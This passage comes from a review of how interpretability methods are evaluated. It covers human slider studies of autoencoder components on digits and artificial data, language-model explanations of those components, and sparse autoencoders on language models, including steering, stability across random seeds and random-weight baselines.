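Zhu and colleagues also compared the explanations with human descriptions using standard measures of text similarity, but these measures were not very informative. For a β-TCVAE trained on MNIST, the model LLaVA-1.5 scored higher than GPT-4-vision on three of the four measures, even though it could generally only describe the images and not explain what the component did.

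The wording of the request can also introduce an assumption. *LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) turns the assumptions behind a generative model into instructions for GPT-4o. For a model meant to be disentangled, the instructions state that two rows "show the same pattern of change despite other variations" and then ask for the pattern. If the statement is true, it could help GPT-4o ignore irrelevant differences. But if the component slants one digit and thickens another, the instructions hide this evidence of entanglement by stating that the two changes are the same. GPT-4o may answer "No clear explanation", but the instructions have already stated that a shared pattern exists.

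A fairer test would show the model the rows without saying whether they came from the same component. Some pairs of rows would come from different components, and some rows from inactive ones. If the model found a shared pattern in mismatched pairs as often as in matched ones, the names it gave would not be evidence that the components had a consistent meaning.

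## Can people recognise and use what the components do?

A name for a component is useful only if it lets people predict what changing the component will do. Ross and colleagues tested whether people can make such predictions by giving them a control for each component and asking them to turn one generated image into another.

### Matching a target

The test starts with two random codes, usually the codes of held-out images. The decoder turns one into a starting image and the other into a target image. The user moves sliders to change the starting image, and a counter shows how closely it matches the target. The user succeeds when the match passes a threshold. Some setting of the sliders always reproduces the target exactly, because the decoder also generated the target.

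People who know what the sliders do should need few moves. Suppose the target digit leans further than the starting digit but its strokes are equally thick. If one slider controls slant, one move is enough. With the clinic's rotated code, raising component a makes the digit lean but also thickens its strokes, and the user has to discover that raising b by the same amount thins them again. With five mixed components, correcting one attribute may take all five sliders.

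Someone who doesn't understand what the sliders do can still succeed by moving one at a time and keeping any change that raises the agreement. Ross and colleagues expected this to be slower and less reliable than using the sliders with understanding. They recorded how many targets people reached, how long they took, how far they moved the sliders and how difficult they found the task, from 1 to 7. They also added up the pixel error over each whole attempt, so long or roundabout routes scored worse. Users could skip a target after 45 seconds of activity on MNIST, or 30 seconds on the other datasets.

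Besides MNIST, the study used dSprites and a set of artificial time series called Sinelines. Each Sinelines series has 64 points and is the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. Its five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. Each condition had 15 online participants, for a total of 90 on the two artificial datasets and 105 on MNIST. Each MNIST participant used one model and tried seven targets. In smaller studies, three students thought aloud while working with the artificial data, and ten did so with MNIST.

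### Results for handwritten digits

The table gives the online results for models with five continuous components, with standard deviations in brackets. The β-TCVAE is the VAE with an extra penalty on total correlation.

| Model | Share of targets reached | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.38 (0.23) | 5.6 |
| VAE | 0.40 (0.31) | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 0.51 (0.31) | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 (0.26) | 5.0 |
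| β-TCVAE given digit labels | 0.73 (0.24) | 3.4 |

People reached about 4.3 of the seven targets with the β-TCVAE, compared with 2.7 with the plain autoencoder. The ordinary VAE was hardly better than the plain autoencoder, and people rated it slightly harder.

The model trained with digit labels also had a row of buttons for choosing the digit. Two random MNIST images show different digits about nine times in ten, so one click usually removed most of the difference between the starting image and the target. This probably explains part of the model's lead. However, eight of the ten students found its continuous components at least partly understandable.

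Increasing the number of continuous components from five to ten barely changed the average success rate, which fell from 0.38 to 0.35 for the plain autoencoder and from 0.73 to 0.71 for the labelled model. But when students rated whether they understood many of the labelled model's components, on a scale from 1 to 5, the average fell from 3.6 with five components to 2.4 with ten. The success rates and the ratings come from different people, but they suggest that users can use sliders they don't feel they understand.

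### The names people gave

The students could type a name beside each slider, and five students worked with each size of model. They agreed most closely on slant. All five students described one component of the smaller labelled model as a rotation or skew, in words such as "Rotation", "LR Skew" and "ccw", for counterclockwise. They named another component "thickness", "Wide" and "width", so they also had trouble separating thickness from width, which researchers had confused in InfoGAN.

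Students often named components learned without labels by listing digits instead of describing a style. For one component of the β-TCVAE, they wrote "3-5-6", "3-5-blob" and "add bottom left". For another, they wrote "diagonal", "rotate" and "4-5-3". Only about one student in five could name any given component of the plain autoencoder.

Some of the best agreement among students was about inactive components. For three of the β-TCVAE's ten components, students wrote "nothing", "ignore", "no" or "x", even though they had not seen the encoder's outputs. Ross and colleagues judged for themselves which names matched and did not calculate a rate of agreement, which would be difficult for free text.

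A fixed list of names makes agreement easier to measure. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021), 300 people labelled traversals of 11 components that a β-VAE had learned from photographs of faces. They chose from 17 options, including "none of the above". On average, 32.1% of people chose the most popular label for a component, compared with 11.82% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 70.5% for the clearest component to 10.9% for the least clear.

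This result shows that the labels were not random. But for an average component, two-thirds of viewers did not choose the label printed beside it, even though they only had to pick it from a list. Higgins and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as confirmation that people can interpret the components.

Researchers who label their own models agree more often. In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) inspected traversals of a 24-component FactorVAE trained on celebrity photographs. They settled on names for 16 components, 14 of them unanimously, and judged the other eight entangled. In an ordinary VAE, every traversal mixed several factors.

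Even the named components did not match concepts one to one. Three were called "hair" and two "background", while others had double names such as "Lighting/Face width". Components that share a name may control different aspects of the same concept for which the raters had no separate words, or they may partly duplicate each other.

How often people agree also depends on what they are asked. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, which did not use an autoencoder, two experts judged whether each learned dimension reflected one concept, several or none. They agreed 90% of the time, but two people can agree that a dimension reflects one concept and still give it different names.

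Published examples can make components look easier to name than they are. *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes links ophthalmic imaging to cardiovascular and neurological traits* made traversals for an autoencoder trained on images of the eye. Many showed only diffuse changes in brightness that were hard to interpret, and it published only the interpretable ones. The other components might still be medically useful, because one reason for using an autoencoder is to find patterns that people can't see.

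### Do disentanglement scores predict human success?

On the artificial data, Ross and colleagues could compare people's success with the models' DCI disentanglement and MIG scores. They also included a model whose sliders controlled the true factors directly. Each participant used all three models, with five targets for each.

| Data | Model | DCI | MIG | Share of targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
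| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Human success rose with both scores on both datasets, but three models per dataset are too few to show how closely the scores track understanding. The sizes of the differences in score and in human success also did not match well. On dSprites, the VAE's MIG was only 0.06 higher than the plain autoencoder's, yet people reached more than three times as many targets with the VAE.

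One student's comments help to explain this. In the dSprites VAE, two sliders moved the shape diagonally, so the model had mixed horizontal and vertical position. Such mixing greatly lowers a model's MIG score. The student found the diagonal movement confusing and had to experiment, but still recognised that both sliders controlled position.

Even with sliders for the true factors, people missed a quarter of the dSprites targets. They had to reach 90% agreement on dSprites but only 75% on MNIST, so success rates can't be compared across datasets.

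### Why static pictures did not separate the models

As a comparison, Ross and colleagues showed people an image and asked whether one of its components was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed either five traversal rows of seven images or exemplars grouped by those three levels. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Data and display | Plain autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
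|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, exemplars | 61% | 76% | 75% |
| dSprites, traversals | 56% | 73% | 60% |
| Sinelines, exemplars | 81% | 67% | 65% |

With exemplars from Sinelines, people did best on the plain autoencoder, the most entangled of the three models. They could answer by finding the picture that looked most like the one in the question, without working out what the component did. One student called this "blind trust" in "visual matching". Matching was especially easy with the plain autoencoder because the curves within its low or high group often looked alike.

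With the true factors, people were almost always right about shape, scale and slope, but did little better than chance on the cyclic factors, rotation and phase, whose low and high groups look alike. Some factors also hide others. For example, when a wave has almost no amplitude, changing its frequency has no visible effect.

The layout of a traversal also affected the answers. People were nearly always right about vertical position in dSprites but struggled with horizontal position, probably because the shape moved in the same direction as the row. With exemplars, accuracy was intermediate for both positions. A student who tried both displays found exemplars easier because they were already sorted into the three categories.

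This comparison shows that correct answers about a traversal can be poor evidence of understanding. It does not prove that sliders are better than traversals for learning what a component does, because the two tests also differed in their questions and feedback, and Ross and colleagues deliberately designed the static test without features they expected to help.

### How strong is the evidence from the slider test?

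The MNIST results exclude anyone who reached no targets. The study kept 88% of participants for the ten-component labelled model but only 42% for the ten-component plain autoencoder. If everyone excluded had reached no targets, including them would lower the success rate from 0.71 to about 0.62 for the labelled model and from 0.35 to about 0.15 for the plain autoencoder. The exclusions therefore probably made the gap look smaller than it was. The people who remained in the plain autoencoder's group may also have been unusually persistent.

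Statistical significance is a bigger problem. Ross and colleagues ran 435 tests, so they lowered the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/435, or about 0.00011. On the artificial data, the difference in success between the plain autoencoder and the true factors was easily significant at this threshold. On MNIST, the difference in success between the five-component plain autoencoder and the labelled model was not (p = 0.0006), although the difference in accumulated pixel error was.

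The threshold is strict because it covers every measure in every experiment. An analysis planned only to compare success rates among the five smaller MNIST models would have tested ten pairs, with a threshold of 0.005. The labelled model would then have clearly beaten the plain autoencoder, but the β-TCVAE would have missed the threshold, since its reported mean and spread imply a p-value of about 0.01. The β-TCVAE's accumulated pixel error was also no lower on average than the plain autoencoder's, although its median was lower. The evidence that a model trained without labels gave people more usable sliders for handwriting is therefore suggestive but not strong.

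Eight of the ten students complained about the measure of agreement. For MNIST, it is the number of pixels that are ink in both images divided by the number that are ink in either. Suppose a vertical stroke is three pixels wide and the target is the same stroke one pixel to the right. They share two columns out of four, so the agreement is 50%, although they look almost identical. If the strokes don't overlap, the agreement is zero whether they are two pixels apart or ten, so users can't see from the counter that they are getting closer. A slider that shifts thin strokes sideways could therefore seem useless.

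A model might also make the task easier by producing a smaller range of images. If all its digits look similar, moving the sliders at random is more likely to produce an image close to the target. The β-TCVAE reconstructed unseen digits less accurately than the plain autoencoder, with an error of 25.4 against 15.5, so it probably had a smaller range.

Ross and colleagues accept that this may have helped but doubt it was the main reason. The labelled model had a lower reconstruction error than the β-TCVAE (20.8), which suggests a larger range, yet people did better with it. On Sinelines, the model with the true factors could reproduce every curve perfectly and still had the highest success rate. People also improved most consistently from earlier to later targets with the labelled model and the true factors, as one would expect if they were learning what the sliders did.

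The Sinelines result answers the objection well. The comparison between the two β-TCVAEs is less convincing, because the digit buttons let users of the labelled model move quickly through its larger range. Neither result settles whether the unlabelled β-TCVAE beat the plain autoencoder because people understood it better. Running a simple program that moves one slider at a time on the same targets would help. If the program also did much better with the unlabelled β-TCVAE, human understanding would not be needed to explain the difference.

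### Later studies with sliders

Few user studies from 2022 to 2026 examined learned components, and most of those with sliders tested interfaces for GANs, not autoencoders. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) includes the slider test among its methods, but no one seems to have repeated the handwriting experiment.

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022), the largest of the later studies, used the same kind of task with faces. Its 138 participants used between one and ten sliders to control StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates realistic portraits. The sliders followed the main directions of variation in the model's codes, found with PCA. Each extra slider increased the number of actions by about 19% and made people less likely to rate the sliders as interpretable. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once.

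They also tested sliders with five preview images along their length, so that each slider displayed a traversal. People tended to work through plain sliders from top to bottom. With previews, they chose sliders more selectively and made fewer moves, but were not significantly faster or more accurate. People learned from the previews how to use the sliders, but could not necessarily explain what each one did. Many participants asked for written labels.

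A high success rate doesn't necessarily show understanding, because people can learn that a slider will fix the current image without forming a concept they could name or apply elsewhere. Dang and colleagues removed the numerical agreement counter because some people in the earlier study had watched it instead of the images.

In *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), 15 students recreated pictures of wild animals, six times with the preview sliders and six times with a new interface. The new interface calculates its directions separately for each neighbourhood of similar codes, so they can follow a curved region more closely. Accuracy was similar, but the new interface took more time and more actions. Students found both interfaces somewhat hard to understand, because some controls changed several features at once and others overlapped. Sometimes the picture with the larger measured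 error looked closer to the target. The students working with MNIST had complained of a similar problem.

In *GANravel* (2023), participants adjusted the directions to disentangle them, then rated how well they had succeeded. The ratings and example images were favourable, but the participants already knew what they meant each direction to do. Asking other people to name the directions would be a harder test.

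### Starting from people's words

Researchers can also collect descriptions first and then look for directions that match the words. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021), Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues did this for BigGAN, which they used to generate scenes such as kitchens and lakes. They showed online workers pairs of images from before and after a move in one of 1,280 directions, and asked them to describe the change in a sentence or two. The 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 distinct concepts, of which 1,372 appeared more than once.

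Most descriptions mentioned several changes, such as more snow and a darker sky. Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that each direction was roughly the sum of separate directions for the words in its description. They found the word directions by minimising

‖WE − D‖² + λ‖E‖²

Each row of W records which words described one direction, and the matching row of D holds the direction itself. E contains the unknown direction for each word, and λ limits the size of these word directions. If "snow" appears in many descriptions alongside different words, the calculation can separate its effect from theirs.

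To test the result, they showed new workers an image and four altered versions, and asked which version showed a given concept. Workers were right 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Accuracy fell to 44% when the change combined two concepts and to 39% when a direction learned from one type of scene was applied to another. The paper reports that people recognised the concept a majority of the time in that last test, but 39% is well below half.

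Among common concepts, workers recognised attributes such as colours 79% of the time, objects 64% and geometric changes 47%. They recognised "angle" in kitchens 13% of the time, which is below chance. Slant and width are also geometric, but they may be easier to see in a plain digit than in a cluttered room.

These directions come from human descriptions, and each one can combine many components, so their success does not show that the generator's own components match human concepts.

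### Human judges looking for shortcuts

For some uses, people only need to name a component roughly. Müller and colleagues, whose lemon and X-ray traversals appeared earlier, look for shortcuts, which are features that predict a label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. A person only has to recognise that a component controls something irrelevant, such as the distance to the camera, so the component does not have to be perfectly disentangled.

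Their method ranks the components by how strongly they relate to the labels. One ranking uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far a component's values for one class would have to move to match its values for another. If two classes have distributions of the same shape centred on −1 and 1, the distance is 2. The other ranking adds up the weights a simple classifier gives to each component. A judge then looks at traversals of the highest-ranked components.

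Across six datasets with 10 or 32 components each, the component that encoded the dataset's shortcut was always among the top three. In celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, this component changed the person's apparent gender. In recordings labelled as real or fake speech, it changed the length of the silence at the start. Heatmaps of the pixels a classifier relied on did not reveal the gender shortcut, because they highlighted the hair and other parts of the face without showing what about them mattered.

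Müller and colleagues argue that a human judge is necessary because a model has no knowledge of which correlations make sense. However, they do not report how many people judged the traversals or how often the judges agreed. Five of the six shortcuts were already known, so anyone familiar with the datasets would have known what to look for. The lemon dataset is the best evidence that the method can reveal something new. Real photographs from that dataset also supported the judge's reading, since those with extreme values of the component were close-ups at one end and distant shots at the other.

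## Does the same test work for the sparse autoencoders used on large models?

Researchers also use autoencoders to look for concepts inside large language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers called activations. Every layer updates this list. A single activation often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, to translate the activations at one layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zeros. Researchers hope that each nonzero number will stand for one concept.

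### A long code instead of a short one

For a list of activations h, the encoder and decoder are

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W and b terms are learned weights, and σ sets negative values to zero, along with small positive ones in some designs. Training commonly minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on the size of the components. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest components and sets the rest to zero.

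Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 components on the 2,304 activations at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. They aimed for 80 to 320 active components at a time. Most of the MNIST models described earlier instead compressed 784 pixels into about ten components, and an informative component such as slant has a meaningful value for every digit. An SAE component is zero for most inputs, so a person can look for what the few inputs that activate it have in common.

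A sparse autoencoder's decoder is also simpler than a VAE's. It multiplies each active component's fixed direction by that component's value and adds up the results. Raising a component therefore moves the activations in the same direction whatever the other components' values are, which isn't true of a VAE's nonlinear decoder. But the rest of the language model is nonlinear, so the effect on the text can still depend on the context.

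### Why sparsity might favour single concepts

SAEs have so many components because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has activations. It can do this by representing each concept as its own direction, with slight overlap between directions, as long as few concepts are present at once.

Sparsity also helps with the rotation problem. Suppose baseball and cooking correspond to perpendicular directions of length 1, and no text is about both. With a component for each, a text about baseball has the code (1, 0) and a sparsity penalty of 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes it to (0.71, 0.71), which reconstructs the activations equally well but has a penalty of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the separate components. SAE training usually fixes the length of the decoder's directions, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty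 by making the components smaller and the directions longer.

If the two concepts always occur together, the penalty is instead lower for a single component that combines them. A text with one unit of each concept has the code (1, 1) and a penalty of 2, whereas one component along the diagonal would give a penalty of 1.41. The argument also doesn't apply directly to handwriting, because every digit has some slant and some thickness.

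*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), an earlier paper on small networks, supports the basic idea. It trained an autoencoder with ten components on just six examples, each from a different category. Of the training penalties it compared, only a sparsity penalty and the paper's own constraints separated the categories.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a much harder test. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of components and the correct sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about two-thirds of the variance in the activations. When some directions were much more common than others, as in most real data, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and the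 other designs 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. As with the clinic's rotated code, good reconstruction was poor evidence that the components were right.

### Steering as a traversal

Changing an SAE component and watching the model's output is called steering. It works much like a latent traversal:

1. Give the language model a prompt and encode its activations at one layer.
2. Set one component to a new value and leave the others alone.
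3. Decode the result and put it in place of the original activations.
4. Run the remaining layers and read the text that the model produces.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example in which Gemma 2 continues the text "She saw a". When one component was increased slightly, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes. A larger increase produced a girl with messy hair, and a still larger one produced only the word "hair", repeated. These continuations suggest a name for the component, but they also show that the test fails when the increase is too large.

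The same approach works when the input is an image. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions and supplies the visual input to the chatbot LLaVA. LLaVA received a blank white image and a request for a love poem. Raising one component made the poem mention the attributes of pencils and eventually describe nothing else. Lowering a "knife" component made LLaVA first mistake the knives in a photograph for wooden utensils and then leave them out, while it still described the strawberries correctly.

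Researchers' explanation for the breakdown is the same as the one for the distorted digits. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models it as a loss of validity when activations move off the manifold they normally occupy. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering along a straight line passed through regions far from the model's natural behaviour, while following the curve of the data gave more natural outputs. One of its examples was the days of the week, which form a cycle, just as the codes for rotated digits formed rings.

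The usable range of steering strengths varies. Anthropic reported in 2024 that steering factors between −5 and 5 did not significantly affect the model abilities it tested. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose a separate strength for each component by trying values from 100 to 575. The two scales are not comparable, so a steering strength means little unless researchers also report how large the component's value normally gets.

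For digits, it is sensible to keep each component within its range in the data, but this may not be enough for language models. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered two models with average activation differences instead of SAE components. The changes that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the median natural change, and changes of natural size had little effect. Replacing the activations at a single layer with those from the target task had less than 2% of the effect of replacing them at all the remaining layers.

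A VAE's decoder receives only the code, so a natural-sized change in an informative component should show up in the image. In a language model, other tokens can carry the original information past the edited layer. If a component doesn't respond to natural-sized steering, that is therefore weaker evidence that it has no meaning than it would be in a VAE. By the same reasoning, a response to very strong steering may not show what the component does in ordinary use. Shih and colleagues tested only two combinations of model and task, so it is unclear how large this problem is for SAEs.

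### What activates a component and what it changes

For a sparse autoencoder, looking at exemplars means reading the inputs that activate a component most strongly. This tests the encoder, whereas steering tests the decoder and the layers after it. The two tests can disagree, as they can with digits.

Arad and colleagues measured this for 100 random components from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They listed the 20 tokens that each component's direction promotes most. A component's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much the probability of the best-ranked token on the list rises when the component is boosted. Few components scored high on both. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones.

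One component responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The "hair" component had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, so someone who named it from its top inputs alone would probably have missed what it does. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that choosing components only by how their activity correlates with a behaviour was not the best way to steer.

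### Steering against simpler methods

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether components match their published names. They took 500 names per layer from an online catalogue, where a language model had written them from each component's top inputs. They then steered Gemma 2 with the matching components while it answered ordinary requests. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

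The table gives results for two layers of the larger model, Gemma 2 9B, including those from a later test by Arad and colleagues. LoRA retrains the model by adding a small set of weights. "Difference in means" steers with the average activations for texts that contain the concept minus the average for texts that don't.

| Method | Tested by | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
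| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe filtering as a two- to threefold improvement. That roughly holds against the earlier SAE results, but their own components scored higher than those even without filtering. Compared with their unfiltered components, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also appears to drop a concept from the average when its component fails, which makes the comparison with LoRA less fair.

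Some of the poor results may be due to the components' published names. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each component detects its concept in text. A randomly chosen text with the concept had about a 70% chance of scoring higher than one without it, compared with 94% for difference in means. When they chose the component using labelled examples instead of its published name, the figure rose to 92%. But the components chosen this way steered no better (0.157 on average, against 0.165 for those chosen by name), which fits the finding that detecting a concept and producing it are different roles.

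Jørgensen and Hansen took the components' names from people instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for components that were active mainly in posts with a given tag. With the names from several forums, steering worked about as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. Steering with randomly chosen components and their catalogue names worked about as badly as in the original test.

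This is good evidence that some SAE components control a concept that people had already named. It is weaker evidence about a typical component, because the method kept at most the 50 best matches from each forum. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking names than for controlling a model in practice. They argue that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since the model was trained to follow instructions. For working out what a component means, that comparison matters less than whether steering produces the named concept at all.

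### Components that change with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the components of each pair using the Hungarian algorithm, which, unlike greedy matching, always finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They counted a component as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

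SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their components, and those trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's components appeared in none of the others. Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their components, and SAEs with the older sparsity penalty shared a larger fraction than TopK SAEs.

Shared components were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones also had clear descriptions. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run can therefore miss concepts that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the concepts the model uses.

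Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 components. On average, a component reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most components reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% average is not directly comparable with the lower figures above, because the language model, SAE size and matching rule were all different.

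Removing the stable components harmed both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly compensated for the unstable components being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable components but 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, which more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

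The unstable components were more than noise, because together they covered much the same set of directions in every run, though each run divided that set differently. This is the rotation problem, limited to one part of the code. A name given to an unstable component may therefore describe one arbitrary axis of a group that is meaningful only as a whole. Agreement between runs is therefore useful for SAEs, as it was for VAEs, and for SAEs it can be calculated for each component separately.

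### Baselines with random weights

Tens of thousands of components are too many for people to read the top inputs of each, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. They then score each description by how well another model can use it to predict which texts activate the component. *C²R* (2026) checked this kind of scoring on 30 components by having three people do the same prediction task. The model's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the scores based on its predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with those based on people's answers.

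A description can be accurate without reflecting anything the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially among the larger models. Scores fell to about chance in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared.

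The likely reason is that text has structure of its own. A random network still responds to the same word in similar ways, so an SAE can find a component for that word, and a judge can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues did find that components in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained models, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. They claim only that the average description score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models.

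This problem matters less for digits. A VAE component that follows slant matches a human concept, even though slant was already present in the images. People who study language models usually want to know which concepts the model has learned and uses, so they also need the comparison with a random model.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their closest baseline kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction throughout training. The table compares fully trained SAEs with the researchers' reported baseline results.

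| Measure | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline is only partly random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, so it has plenty of room to learn. Baselines with completely fixed random encoders or decoders explained only about 60% of the variance and were worse at editing facts, but one with fixed decoder directions matched the trained SAE at detecting concepts in one setting (0.70). Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of components, some will match a concept by chance. Picking the best component can therefore mislead in the same way as picking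 the best of many training runs.

### What people see in the components

The CLIP study also included a test with 71 people. Each of the 1,000 questions showed two sets of 16 images, and participants chose the set that looked more focused on a single thing. Each set contained the images that most strongly activated one component or one of the network's own units. Three participants answered each question, and the majority answer was used.

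The study checked an automatic score that measures how similar a component's activating images are, according to a separate image network. The majority agreed with the score 79.0% of the time, ranging from 55.7% when the two scores were nearly equal to 93.5% when they were far apart. By this score, about 90% of SAE components were more focused than CLIP's own units, even when the SAE had no more components than CLIP had units. A longer code therefore can't explain the result, which favours sparsity itself as the explanation.

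The participants judged whether the images belonged together, without naming what they shared. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) similarly argues that a component is interpretable if a person can tell which examples activate it, with or without a verbal description. This standard allows for concepts that have no agreed name, which also came up with the digit sliders, but it tests only the encoder. None of these studies asked people to predict what steering a component would do, which would be the closest equivalent of the slider test.

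Making an SAE wider does not reliably make its components easier to understand. In the CLIP study, the best components kept improving as the SAE grew, but the scores across all components fell once it had more than four times as many components as CLIP had units. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched components of image SAEs with human-labelled attributes, then changed one attribute of an image at a time. In wider SAEs, the matched components could respond less selectively to these changes, and moderate sizes gave the best balance. This test shares the main advantage of dSprites, known changes to single factors, but also its limitation, since it can only check components against labelled attributes.
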